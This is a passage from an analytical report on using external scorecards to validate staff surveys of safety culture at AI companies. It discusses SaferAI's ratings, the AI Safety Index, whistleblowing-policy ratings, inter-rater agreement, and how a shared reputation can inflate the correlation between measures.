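The Summer 2025 scores are averages, and the same average can come from reviewers who agreed or from reviewers who disagreed sharply. For example, xAI scored 1.85 in governance. That could be the average of two reviewers' grades, as could the other six companies' governance scores. It could not be the average of three, because their grades would have to add up to 5.55 and every grade has only one decimal place. If there were two reviewers, they could have given xAI a C and a C-, or an A- and an F.

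The information-sharing scores in that edition all match the value of a single letter grade, as they would if only one person had graded the domain. This is an inference, because the Future of Life Institute did not publish the number of reviewers per domain. In the next edition, the institute required at least three reviewers for a domain score. The method described for Summer 2026 does not mention a minimum.

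There is still a good case for keeping each reviewer's grades confidential. The reviewers are named, and many work in a field where AI companies offer research funding and access to models. Some might grade more generously if a company could see who had given it an F. Companies could also put pressure on the harshest reviewer before the next edition. Replacing names with codes might not do much to hide who gave which grade, since the panel is small, its members have known specialities and the report quotes their comments.

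But the institute could publish a measure of disagreement for each domain without revealing anyone's grades. The average standard deviation between reviewers and the number of reviewers would be enough for the calculation above. It could also give the full grades to an outside statistician under a confidentiality agreement.

### What the index can support

The index has some advantages as a criterion. It comes out about twice a year with a stated cut-off date, so a researcher can run a staff survey over the same period. Most indicators carry over from one edition to the next, and all 35 carried over from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026. The reviewers' names are public, so readers can look up their expertise and affiliations.

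The index's most useful feature is probably its published evidence. The Summer 2026 grading sheets run to about 85 pages, and the companies' survey answers are in a separate appendix. A researcher could give the governance sheet to new reviewers, ask for a separate grade on reporting culture, and measure how well the reviewers agree. This would show whether informed people can reach similar judgements about culture from the available material, but not whether the original panel agreed or whether the evidence was any good.

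The index does not support a claim about *level*, one of the three claims a researcher might want to make. Reviewers grade against absolute descriptions rather than on a curve, but those descriptions are no more tied to consequences than other expert ratings of AI companies are.

The evidence sheets are more useful than the scores for studying change over time. Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy when the Summer 2025 edition came out, and the institute advised it to publish one. By Summer 2026 it had published one, and its governance grade had risen from B- to B since the winter. The new policy may have contributed to the higher grade, but a staff survey might well find no difference in how people feel about raising concerns. A researcher could take dated events from the sheets, such as the firing of a critic, and check whether staff answers changed afterwards.

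The index is better for ranking companies, though only into broad groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have come first, second and third in each of the last three editions, with third place at least 0.53 points ahead of fourth. The chance that a staff survey of all nine companies would put the same three on top by luck is 1 in 84. Such a result would be evidence that the survey tracks something the reviewers also see, but that could be openness or the size of the safety team rather than culture. Below the top three, the overall order is too unstable to test a survey against, and the governance grades don't help much because four of the six remaining companies have an F.

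## Choosing among the other scorecards and commitment trackers

A researcher could also test a culture survey against ratings from several other groups, which cover many of the companies in the AI Safety Index, but none of these groups rates safety culture directly. The closest measures are SaferAI's three criteria on culture, one item on the power of safety teams in a study of promises made to the White House, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's ratings of how openly companies publish their whistleblowing policies. The other scorecards are less related to culture, but some are useful as checks.

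### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only each company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues covered the twelve companies that had published one as promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Scorers rate each framework on 65 weighted criteria. They give 0% if the framework doesn't mention a criterion, 50% for moderate coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage, and can also give 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

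One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance, including culture. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The process didn't include a step for companies to reply or produce a figure for how often the scorers initially disagreed. But SaferAI published its reasoning and any relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone can check a score against the text.

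In 2024, SaferAI rated companies on all their public documents, including research papers. It later narrowed its evidence to the frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour larger companies. This makes the comparison fairer in that respect, but a company now gets no credit for a good policy that it describes only in other documents.

SaferAI still maintains the ratings, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026. The paper's older scores are based on the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally. A researcher should therefore use the current ratings and record which version of each framework they cover.

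The three culture criteria are also about wording:

- **Tone from the top:** the framework has language showing a strong commitment to managing risk.
- **Risk culture:** the framework commits the company to building a risk culture, or describes parts of one, such as training and safety drills.
- **Speak-up culture:** the framework has clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to letting staff report breaches.

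NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, at 75%, for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50%, based on mandatory information security training.

The three criteria make up 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so culture contributes at most 2.5 points to a company's overall score. That can still change the ranking when scores are close. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall (34% to 33%), and its higher culture score (63% to 20%) adds about 1.1 points to the difference. Researchers studying culture should use the three criteria on their own rather than the total, because culture has so little effect on it.

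### Why xAI does well on culture and fails on governance

xAI scored 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture. Its average across the three culture criteria is 58%, second only to Anthropic's. Yet the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave xAI an F for governance and accountability.

SaferAI's reasons for the scores explain much of the difference. SaferAI based the 50% for risk culture on a line in xAI's framework about surveying employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results. Employees would be forecasting technical progress, not saying whether they could delay a launch, and the framework lists the survey among things that xAI "may publish".

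The 75% for speak-up culture comes from two short passages. One is a promise that employees can anonymously report breaches of the framework and will be protected from retaliation. The other refers to protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Stelling and colleagues found these passages clear but not very detailed.

The index's reviewers graded something broader than one document. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute also recorded in its evidence that the company had dropped its status as a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose.

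SaferAI measured what xAI had promised in a document from August 2025, while the index's reviewers judged the company's structure, policies and record as of June 2026. Neither measured whether xAI employees report their concerns or what happens when they do.

Other companies show the same difference between a framework's wording and the quality of a whistleblowing policy:

| Company | Risk culture (SaferAI) | Speak-up culture (SaferAI) | Whistleblowing policy quality (AI Safety Index, 0–10) |
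|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 4.7 |
| xAI | 50% | 75% | 1.0 |

SaferAI gives Google DeepMind no credit for speak-up culture because the company's framework does not cover it. But Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and the company gave more details in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. SaferAI's score therefore depends partly on which document a company puts its whistleblowing rules in.

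The institute's scores have problems too. The institute gave xAI zero for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework, although xAI promised to do so in its August 2025 framework. The institute lists only xAI's answers to its Winter 2025 survey as the source for xAI's scores, so it may have overlooked the promise. It may also have found the promise too vague, or xAI may have changed the wording since. Full marks on this item would have raised xAI's policy score by only about 0.5, still leaving it far behind Meta.

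SaferAI's overall governance scores agree more closely with the index about xAI. SaferAI gave xAI 16%, below the median of 20%. But it gave Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%) even lower scores, whereas both have higher grades than xAI in the index.

SaferAI's culture scores are also unreliable for measuring change. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of ratings from July 2025, which also had 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the governance scores from that month. Between July and the later paper, xAI's governance score fell from 23% to 16%, but its culture score rose from 50% to 58%.

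In between, xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version that said it "may" do several things it had firmly committed to before. xAI's culture score rose because SaferAI raised its mark for "tone from the top" from 25% to 50%, partly for statements about how seriously xAI takes safety. A researcher who treated the higher score as an improvement in culture would have missed the weaker commitments.

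Some changes may come from the scorers. OpenAI's speak-up score rose from 1% to 25% over the same period, but Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. Most likely, SaferAI either scored the same text differently or corrected a mistake, since 1% is not a value on its scale.

These scores may be most useful as a list of promises to check with staff. If xAI's employees said in a survey that they could not report breaches anonymously, their answers would disagree with SaferAI's score of 75%. That disagreement would not be a reason to doubt the survey, because it would show that the company was not keeping a promise or that its staff had never heard of it.

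### The study of White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no items and scored every company on each. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

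The team, led from Stanford, Brown and Harvard, used only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. It excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. A "no" therefore means that the scorers found no adequate document, not that the company had broken its commitment. Two authors scored every item separately, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The process had no round for companies to reply. The study was done only once, so its scores will become less useful with time.

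Some items are easy to pass. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically pass the four items on identifying AI-generated audio and images, which are together worth 13 percentage points. The team also credited a company's good steps even if its other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, passed the item on protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

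#### How well the two scorers agreed

The study discloses more about agreement between scorers than the AI Safety Index or SaferAI do. The two authors gave the same initial score in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement".

But that figure includes agreement by chance. About 53% of the final scores were a yes. If both scorers had said yes 53% of the time at random, they would both have said yes in 28% of cases and no in 22%, and so would have agreed in 50%. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that removes this expected agreement:

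κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the usual convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", so the agreement here was moderate. To reach 0.61, the scorers would have had to agree in about 387 cases instead of 363.

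This kappa is an estimate, because it uses the share of yeses in the final scores instead of each scorer's own share. The difference probably doesn't matter much. If each scorer's share was anywhere between 40% and 65%, kappa would be between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The estimate also applies only to the initial scores. Discussion may have made the final scores more reliable, but another team could have settled the 117 disagreements differently. Moderate agreement is a reasonable result for such loosely worded commitments, but it suggests that researchers should give little weight to a difference of one or two items between companies.

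#### Who has empowered safety teams?

The item closest to safety culture measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which usually deal with harmful uses of its products. To pass, a company had to identify such a team in its documents and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Authority matters to safety culture because a team without it will tend to be overruled when safety conflicts with a launch date.

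Only Google and Inflection passed the item that matters most for culture. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process, and both allowed their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. A high total did not guarantee a pass. OpenAI and Anthropic failed the item despite having the two highest overall scores, while Inflection passed with a total of 37%.

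A company could give its safety researchers real influence and still fail the "trust and safety team" item. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a senior officer responsible for its safety framework, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. They gave OpenAI 90% for a safety group that advises its leaders, although those leaders can also make decisions without the group. Neither arrangement is necessarily a "trust and safety team", so the item doesn't establish that safety staff have more power at Inflection than at Anthropic.

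Vague wording adds to the problem, and Wang and colleagues cite the commitment containing this item as their clearest example of it. The kappa of 0.51 covers all 30 items, including some that nearly every company passed, so agreement on this item could have been much lower.

Raw agreement would be especially misleading here because so few companies passed. If each scorer had passed two of the 16 companies at random, they would have agreed on about 78% of companies on average. Suppose both had passed Google, and each had also passed one company that the other failed. Raw agreement would be 14 out of 16, or 88%, but kappa would be 0.43.

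With only two passes, the item also cannot be used to rank companies. It would be more useful to ask staff whether a safety team has delayed or changed a launch in the past year, and what happened to the people who asked for the delay or change.

### Ratings of whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, supports insiders who want to raise concerns about AI companies. It also rates how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, using three levels. A company passes level 0 if it discloses minimal information about its policy, level 1 if the policy and system are public, and level 2 if it also publishes outcomes.

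AIWI's *AI Companies* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six pass level 0, only OpenAI passes level 1, and none passes level 2. The table is out of date for Anthropic, which has since published its policy.

These ratings are easy to verify but narrow. *Call on AI Companies*, a post about AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies, says that AIWI does not evaluate a policy's content, the company's culture or past retaliation. OpenAI leads the table, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes its policy as general, with few specific protections. OpenAI's reporting channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

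A policy can also be fairly good without being public. Google DeepMind fails AIWI's level 1, but its policy scored slightly higher for quality than OpenAI's in the AI Safety Index. Staff may know about protections that outsiders can't see, so their answers to a culture survey may not match AIWI's levels at all.

Some companies were supportive of AIWI's work, but The Information reports that one unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. How a company responds to a request to publish its policy may be better evidence about its culture than whether it passes level 1, though a letter from a company's lawyers does not show how managers treat staff.

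### Commitment trackers and broader scorecards

A commitment tracker is a scorecard that covers only the promises a company has made. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which follows the promises companies made at the 2024 summit. The most basic of these, publishing a safety framework, is easy to check. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral and Z.ai (under its old name, Zhipu AI). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

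The AI Safety Index gives Mistral and DeepSeek the same F for safety frameworks, although only Mistral had promised to publish one. The difference could matter to a culture researcher, because a company that drops a public promise when it becomes inconvenient may treat its internal rules the same way. But a tracker can also reward companies for avoiding promises, since they then have none to break. And a few policy staff can write a framework without any change in how engineers work.

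AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of safety practices and gives each company a percentage. Its scores can differ sharply from SaferAI's. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and SaferAI gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to their own focus on commitments in frameworks, where Meta is more explicit about how it models risks. Other scorecards also count safety research and model documentation.

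Stein-Perlman endorses the site's written comments more than its numbers, so a correlation with the percentages would rely on the weaker part of the site. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to 15 September 2025, but the site is still useful as a record of what an attentive outsider knew about each company at that time. A researcher could use it to check whether a staff survey from late 2025 revealed anything not already public.

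The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another Stanford-led project, rates what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues describe it as an annual index with 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society, but not safety culture.

That makes the 2025 edition a poor criterion for a culture survey but a good test of discriminant validity. If a survey's scores match the AI Safety Index well but match the transparency index even better, the survey may be measuring openness, perhaps because staff at open companies are proud of it and answer every question more favourably. A survey that matches the governance grades but not the transparency scores would be more convincing, if there were enough companies to tell the two patterns apart.

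eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also mentions an assessment of risk management that UC Berkeley published in April 2026. Its subject is close to SaferAI's, so it could help to show whether a company's rating depends on who does the scoring. Risk management is broader than culture, however, so before using the overall result, a researcher should look for separate items on staff training, reporting concerns and the authority to stop a launch.

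### Which scorecard suits which purpose

Coverage limits how much any of these scorecards can add to the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's paper covers 12 companies, but only five of the nine in the index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The White House study covers 16 companies, but only four of those five, leaving out xAI. With four companies, a survey's ranking would have to match the study's perfectly for the agreement to be statistically significant.

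The scorecards are also not independent, so a researcher can't simply add them up as separate opinions. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for its grades on existential safety, and support from AIWI for its analysis of whistleblowing policies.

For these reasons, most of the scorecards are better for checking a particular claim about a company than for calculating a correlation with a culture survey.

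| Purpose | Scorecard | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a company's written promises on culture with what its staff report | SaferAI's three culture criteria | They reward the wording of a single document |
| See how often careful scorers disagree about the same public evidence | White House study | The evidence ends in December 2024, and only one item is close to culture |
| Check whether outsiders can read a company's whistleblowing policy | AIWI's ratings | They ignore the policy's quality and are partly out of date |
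| Tell a broken promise from one that a company never made | Seoul Commitment Tracker | A company can keep a promise to publish without changing how its staff work |
| Test whether a survey is measuring openness instead of culture | Foundation Model Transparency Index | It is not a measure of culture, so a match with it would not support the survey |
| Find out what was already public before a survey in late 2025 | AI Lab Watch | It has had no updates since September 2025 |
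| Get a second rating of risk management to set beside SaferAI's | UC Berkeley's assessment | Good procedures do not show that staff follow them |

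## Tracing the evidence that ratings and culture measures share

Two scorecards, or a scorecard and a culture instrument, can agree without confirming each other if they use the same evidence. For example, Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues cite this promise in support of Anthropic's 90% for speak-up culture. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute lists the same promise under "Culture" on the grading sheet for safety frameworks. The institute also gives Anthropic 9 out of 10 for a related item on whistleblowing policy quality, and records the company's 2024 decision to give up such clauses as evidence on reporting culture.

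One promise therefore contributes to a SaferAI score and to two domains of the index. If a staff survey asks whether people who leave can criticise the company, the promise will probably affect those answers too. A shared public signal is a public fact or impression that affects both an instrument and a rating. This one does little harm because it changes what staff can do, but a vague sense that a company is "one of the responsible ones" is more of a problem.

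### Building a source-overlap table

A source-overlap table has a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each rating and instrument. In a full version, each row is one dated document or event, and the researcher marks in each column whether its scorers used that evidence directly, learned of it second-hand or didn't use it.

The researcher should trace each item to its origin. The index's entry on the executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 cites the Wall Street Journal. A team that cites another outlet's summary of that story is relying on the same evidence. The researcher should also check dates, because staff who answer a survey in May can't be reacting to an article published in June.

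The table below groups the evidence into seven types. It includes a hypothetical instrument, in which a team scores culture on four public indicators: whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how many safety staff have resigned, what its leaders say about risk, and its latest AI Safety Index grade. Staff surveys have no evidence file, so the last column shows how each type of evidence could reach the staff who answer them.

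| Evidence | AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) | SaferAI's ratings | Invented indicator set | Anonymous staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Direct | Direct, and the only evidence | None | Staff work under them, and some helped write them |
| System cards (developers' reports on a model's tests and risks) | Direct | None | None | Some staff ran the tests |
| Whistleblowing policies | Direct | Only passages in the framework | Direct | Staff may have read or used them |
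| Resignations | Direct | None | Direct | Staff knew the person and may have read the coverage |
| Press investigations | Direct | None | Second-hand, through reports of resignations | Staff may have read them |
| Leaders' statements | Direct | Only passages in the framework | Direct | Staff hear these and internal ones |
| Earlier scorecards | Direct | None | Direct | Staff may know their company's grade |

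All four invented indicators also appear in the index's evidence, so a match between the indicators and the index would be very hard to interpret. The overlap with SaferAI is much smaller. It would also be small with the White House study, which used only what companies had published themselves.

The survey column has no empty cells, but staff also have private knowledge about nearly every row. They may know why a colleague really resigned, or that nobody reads the safety framework. A survey overlaps with a scorecard only to the extent that staff base their answers on public information.

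Ratings and culture measures can also share gaps in the public record. Other teams that search the press for whistleblowing cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral will probably find as little as the Future of Life Institute did. If two teams both ranked those three companies last for lack of evidence, their rankings of all nine companies would, on average, agree fairly well, even if they ordered the other six at random.

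### What the scorecards take from one another

The Future of Life Institute openly uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks. The index's reviewers do all the scoring themselves, but they answer much the same questions about much the same documents as SaferAI does.

SaferAI's paper and the index both cover five companies. The paper ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, and the index's safety frameworks grades give the same order with Meta and Google DeepMind swapped, so ρ is 0.9. Two groups of readers therefore reached similar conclusions about the frameworks, even though SaferAI read older versions of some of them. Their agreement doesn't show that either group has learned how the companies behave.

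Agreement is weaker where the evidence differs more. SaferAI's governance scores put xAI third and Google DeepMind last, while the index's governance grades swap those two positions, which lowers ρ to 0.6. Shared evidence may explain the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, but the two governance ratings also cover different subjects, and five companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The institute starts with AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, then adds work published since the list's last update and work by companies that AI Lab Watch does not cover. The two lists therefore overlap most on older research by the companies that AI Lab Watch covers.

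The institute gets help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and also has its own scale for how much of a whistleblowing policy is public. The scale runs from no transparency, through published fragments and a full published policy, to published outcomes. AIWI's levels follow nearly the same steps, so the two scales will tend to agree about a company regardless of its culture.

Evidence also repeats within the index. The "Culture" item on the safety frameworks sheet covers reporting channels and protection from retaliation, which reviewers also consider under governance. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, the evidence on Anthropic's whistleblowing transparency was a commitment in its safety framework and a company post about carrying it out. The safety frameworks and governance grades therefore don't give a researcher two separate tests of a survey.

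Successive editions also share evidence. The Summer 2026 edition has entries on reporting culture for six companies, and three of those entries (Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba Cloud) only repeat material from the winter edition. The institute tells reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, but Alibaba Cloud's entry has nothing newer than its 2021 case. Some of the stability in the index's ranking may come from reviewers assessing the same evidence again.

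The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has a page on lab safety culture that cites AI Safety Index grades and staff departures as evidence of culture. That is reasonable in an overview for general readers, but a researcher who scored companies from the page and then compared those scores with the index would partly be comparing the index with itself.

### How two weak measures can agree closely

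A simple model shows how much agreement a shared reputation can produce. Let *C* be a company's true safety culture and *P* its public reputation, and suppose for now that the two are uncorrelated. A rating *R* and an instrument *I* each depend a little on culture and a lot on reputation:

R = 0.3C + 0.8P + e₁

I = 0.3C + 0.8P + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent of each other and of everything else. All the other variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Culture contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of each measure and reputation contributes 0.8² = 0.64, which leaves 0.27 for error.

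The correlation between the rating and the instrument is the sum of what they share:

0.3² + 0.8² = 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73

But the rating and the culture measure each correlate with actual culture at only 0.3. A researcher who studied nine companies and found a correlation of 0.73 between the two would probably be pleased, since a result that strong is unlikely to arise by chance and is much stronger than anything in the study of American nuclear plants. Yet nearly 90% of that correlation would come from reputation.

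Averaging nine ratings of the same kind, instead of using one, would raise the correlation with culture only from 0.30 to 0.34, because averaging reduces the independent errors but not the effect of reputation, which the ratings share. If all their errors were independent, including any from reputation, the correlation would reach 0.69.

The weights are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. But researchers in other fields have found evidence that raters influence each other, and their methods could be adapted.

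### College rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American colleges, partly by asking presidents and deans to rate other colleges. In *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, Bastedo and Bowman (2009) studied whether the published rankings then change what those presidents and deans think.

They start with Oberlin College, which ranked fifth among liberal arts colleges in 1983 and 1987, when the magazine ranked colleges by reputation alone. In 1988 the magazine added statistics on students and resources, and Oberlin dropped out of the top ten. Over the following years its reputation among other colleges gradually fell towards its new rank, although the college had changed little.

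To see whether this was a general pattern, Bastedo and Bowman studied the top 25 liberal arts colleges and the top 25 national universities of 1989. They predicted each one's peer rating in 2006 from its 1989 ranking, its 1989 peer rating and the change in its quality over the period. They measured quality by graduation and retention, faculty resources, selectivity and finances.

The early ranking predicted the later peer rating even after controlling for the other two. For liberal arts colleges, a ranking one standard deviation better in 1989 was associated with a peer rating about half a standard deviation better 17 years later. The effect for universities was about half as large.

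Peer ratings make up 25% of the overall ranking score, so the two would be related even if deans ignored the rankings. Bastedo and Bowman therefore tested the reverse path and found that early peer ratings did not significantly predict later rankings. This supports their view that the rankings influenced the deans.

Their further claim that their controls rule out a simple delay in recognising quality seems too strong. They controlled for changes in quality after 1989 but not for its level in 1989, which the ranking also reflected. The result would be much the same if deans had gradually learned which colleges had been better all along.

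Labels seemed to matter as well as ranks. In a larger sample of 287 institutions, those in the magazine's second and third tiers in 1992 had lower peer ratings in 2000 than top-tier institutions with similar earlier ratings. The letter grades in the AI Safety Index might have the same effect. Anthropic narrowly missed a B-. If it had received one, a reader who remembered only the letter could easily have thought the higher grade reflected a real difference in practice.

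For liberal arts colleges, the 1989 ranking predicted peer ratings in 1995, and the 1995 ranking predicted peer ratings in 2000, but the 2000 ranking did not predict peer ratings in 2006. If rankings influence later ratings most when they are new, the AI Safety Index is a concern because it is only two years old. Experts who rate AI companies in 2027 will often already know the Index's grades. Six of the seven reviewers for the Summer 2026 edition had also graded the previous edition.

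### Corruption indexes

Transparency International and the World Bank Institute each combine many ratings of corruption into a single score per country. The usual case for this is that the ratings' errors will cancel out. Knack (2006), in *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia*, argues that the gain is much smaller than the indexes' users think, because the ratings are not independent.

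Some of the experts who produce these ratings check each other's scores and adjust their own outliers. The World Bank's staff, for instance, often adjust their country ratings to fit other sources. Even raters who don't compare scores can give ratings that aren't independent if they read the same publications.

Timing is one way to detect this. The economist Johann Lambsdorff showed that the Economist Intelligence Unit's corruption ratings closely followed earlier ratings from the World Economic Forum, but not the Forum's ratings for the same year. Independent observers would normally agree most closely when rating the same year. According to Knack, the unit's analysts may have used the latest Forum ratings they could get.

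A similar test is possible with AI companies. The order of the index's lower-ranked companies changed almost completely between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. If a culture instrument used in summer 2026 reproduced the winter order, a researcher might suspect that the winter grades had influenced it. The same result could also occur without any influence if culture changes slowly and the summer grades are noisy. With so few companies, the test can provide only weak evidence.

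A long list of sources can also come from a small number of informants. Iceland's score in Transparency International's 2002 index came from six sources, but these were three successive years of just two surveys of executives, one by the World Economic Forum and one by the business school IMD. Knack points out that in such a small country, many of the same executives probably answered both. The number of people who have worked on safety inside AI companies and will talk about it is also small, so a journalist, an index reviewer and a researcher conducting interviews could all be relying on the same former employee.

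Knack considers surveys of ordinary businesses more independent than expert ratings. A manager asked what share of revenue the firm pays in bribes has little reason to look up the country's corruption score. The World Economic Forum instead asks executives to compare their country with a world standard, which may encourage some to check a ranking first.

The wording of a staff survey could make the same difference. Staff can answer "In the past six months, has anyone asked you to skip or shorten a safety test?" from their own experience, but they may answer "How does your company compare with other AI companies on safety?" based on the news or the AI Safety Index itself.

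Knack also suggests that three different kinds of source, such as a survey of firms, a survey of households and an expert assessment, may be more informative than nine expert assessments. By that reasoning, one staff survey would add more to the AI Safety Index than several further scorecards based on public documents.

### Removing reputation from the correlation

If reputation inflates agreement, an obvious response is to measure it and remove it statistically. A partial correlation does this by comparing what is left of two measures after subtracting everything that a third variable predicts. In the model above, reputation correlates at 0.8 with both the rating and the instrument, so the partial correlation is

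(0.73 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

The subtraction removes something unrelated to culture, so agreement falls from 0.73 to 0.25 while each measure's correlation with culture rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

This assumes that reputation and culture are unrelated, which is unlikely. If safety researchers keep resigning because managers ignore them, the company's culture will hurt its reputation.

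For example, suppose that reputation correlates with culture at 0.6, and that the rating and the instrument each equal 0.85 times reputation plus independent error. Both are then related to culture only through reputation, yet they correlate at 0.85² ≈ 0.72, almost the same as before.

| | Reputation unrelated to culture | Reputation partly reflects culture |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and instrument | 0.73 | 0.72 |
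| Correlation of each with culture | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between them, holding reputation constant | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation of what remains of each with culture | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second case, the measures are better before the correction, but the correction removes all their information about culture. An analyst who saw the partial correlation fall to zero might conclude that the instrument was worthless, even though it had been tracking culture fairly well.

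The data could not show which case applied, because with nine companies, an observed partial correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.81.

Reputation is also difficult to measure. A researcher might ask people who follow the news but have no inside knowledge to rate each company. If their ratings correlated with true reputation at 0.7, the partial correlation in the first case would be 0.61 instead of 0.25. Much of reputation's influence would remain, but the researcher might believe they had removed it.

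Research on *Fortune* magazine's "most admired" companies had the same problem. *Fortune* asks executives, directors and financial analysts to rate companies on eight qualities, including their products and their responsibility to the community. Brown and Perry showed in 1994 that companies' past financial performance strongly influenced the ratings, an example of the halo effect. They proposed predicting the ratings from financial results and using only the part of each rating that those results could not explain.

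Removing the effect of financial results from a rating makes sense for a quality such as community responsibility, if profits have little to do with it. But good managers tend to produce good financial results, so the same adjustment to a rating of management also removes some evidence of good management. Similarly, a researcher studying AI companies could reasonably remove the influence of a company's fame or the popularity of its products, but removing the influence of its reputation for safety would probably discard some of what the instrument was meant to detect.

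It therefore makes sense to report the correlation with and without the correction, and to explain why reputation should or shouldn't carry information about culture. It is better to prevent the overlap, for example by withholding some of the evidence from raters, than to try to subtract it later.

### When everyone should use the same evidence

There is a good argument that none of this is a fault. Competent raters will all use good evidence, so they will tend to agree. For example, every assessment of how Meta treats critics should take into account the arbitration ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir. A rater who ignored the ruling to stay independent would produce a worse rating.

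In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi rejected 11 criticisms, made in four papers, of the World Bank governance indicators they created, which include a corruption index. They argued that ratings based on similar data may correlate simply because they are accurate. *U.S. News* has made a related argument for its peer ratings, saying that the colleges with the best reputations also tend to have the best data on graduation, retention and admissions, according to Inside Higher Ed.

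They may be right, but a correlation between ratings can't show that, because it would be just as high if the shared evidence were misleading. Corruption researchers can at least compare ratings with firms' own reports of the bribes they pay. The magazine's data on colleges are weaker support, since presidents and deans can read those figures before they rate any college.

Whether a culture measure and a rating can acceptably share evidence depends first on the researcher's goal. A researcher who wants the best estimate of Meta's culture should use all reliable evidence, including whatever the index used. But shared evidence is a problem when the goal is to test whether a new culture instrument works. If the same ruling lowers Meta's score on both the instrument and the rating, their agreement on that point doesn't show whether the instrument would have detected the problem without the ruling.

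Even for estimating culture, the defence holds only if the shared evidence is accurate and relevant. The ruling against the former Meta director meets that standard fairly well, because its terms are on record. The firing at OpenAI is less clear, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's stated reason was the real one, though its staff may know more. If the public version is misleading, everyone who relies on it will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will make the error look well supported.

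Raters also need to examine the original evidence themselves. If ten experts each read a company's contract terms and find them restrictive, they have made ten judgements. If nine of them read only the tenth expert's summary, their ratings are closer to one judgement. The search for evidence must be equally thorough for every company, or raters will agree that the companies with the most press coverage have the worst cultures.

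The dates in a source-overlap table can help identify agreement that shared evidence doesn't explain. Suppose staff at one company report in a January survey that they are afraid to raise concerns, and nothing about this is public. In June a journalist reveals that the company has been threatening critics, and the next edition of the index lowers the company's governance grade. The article could not have influenced the staff's answers, so this match would be better evidence of the survey's validity than a high correlation with grades that were already public.

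## Testing whether the ratings agree, and on what

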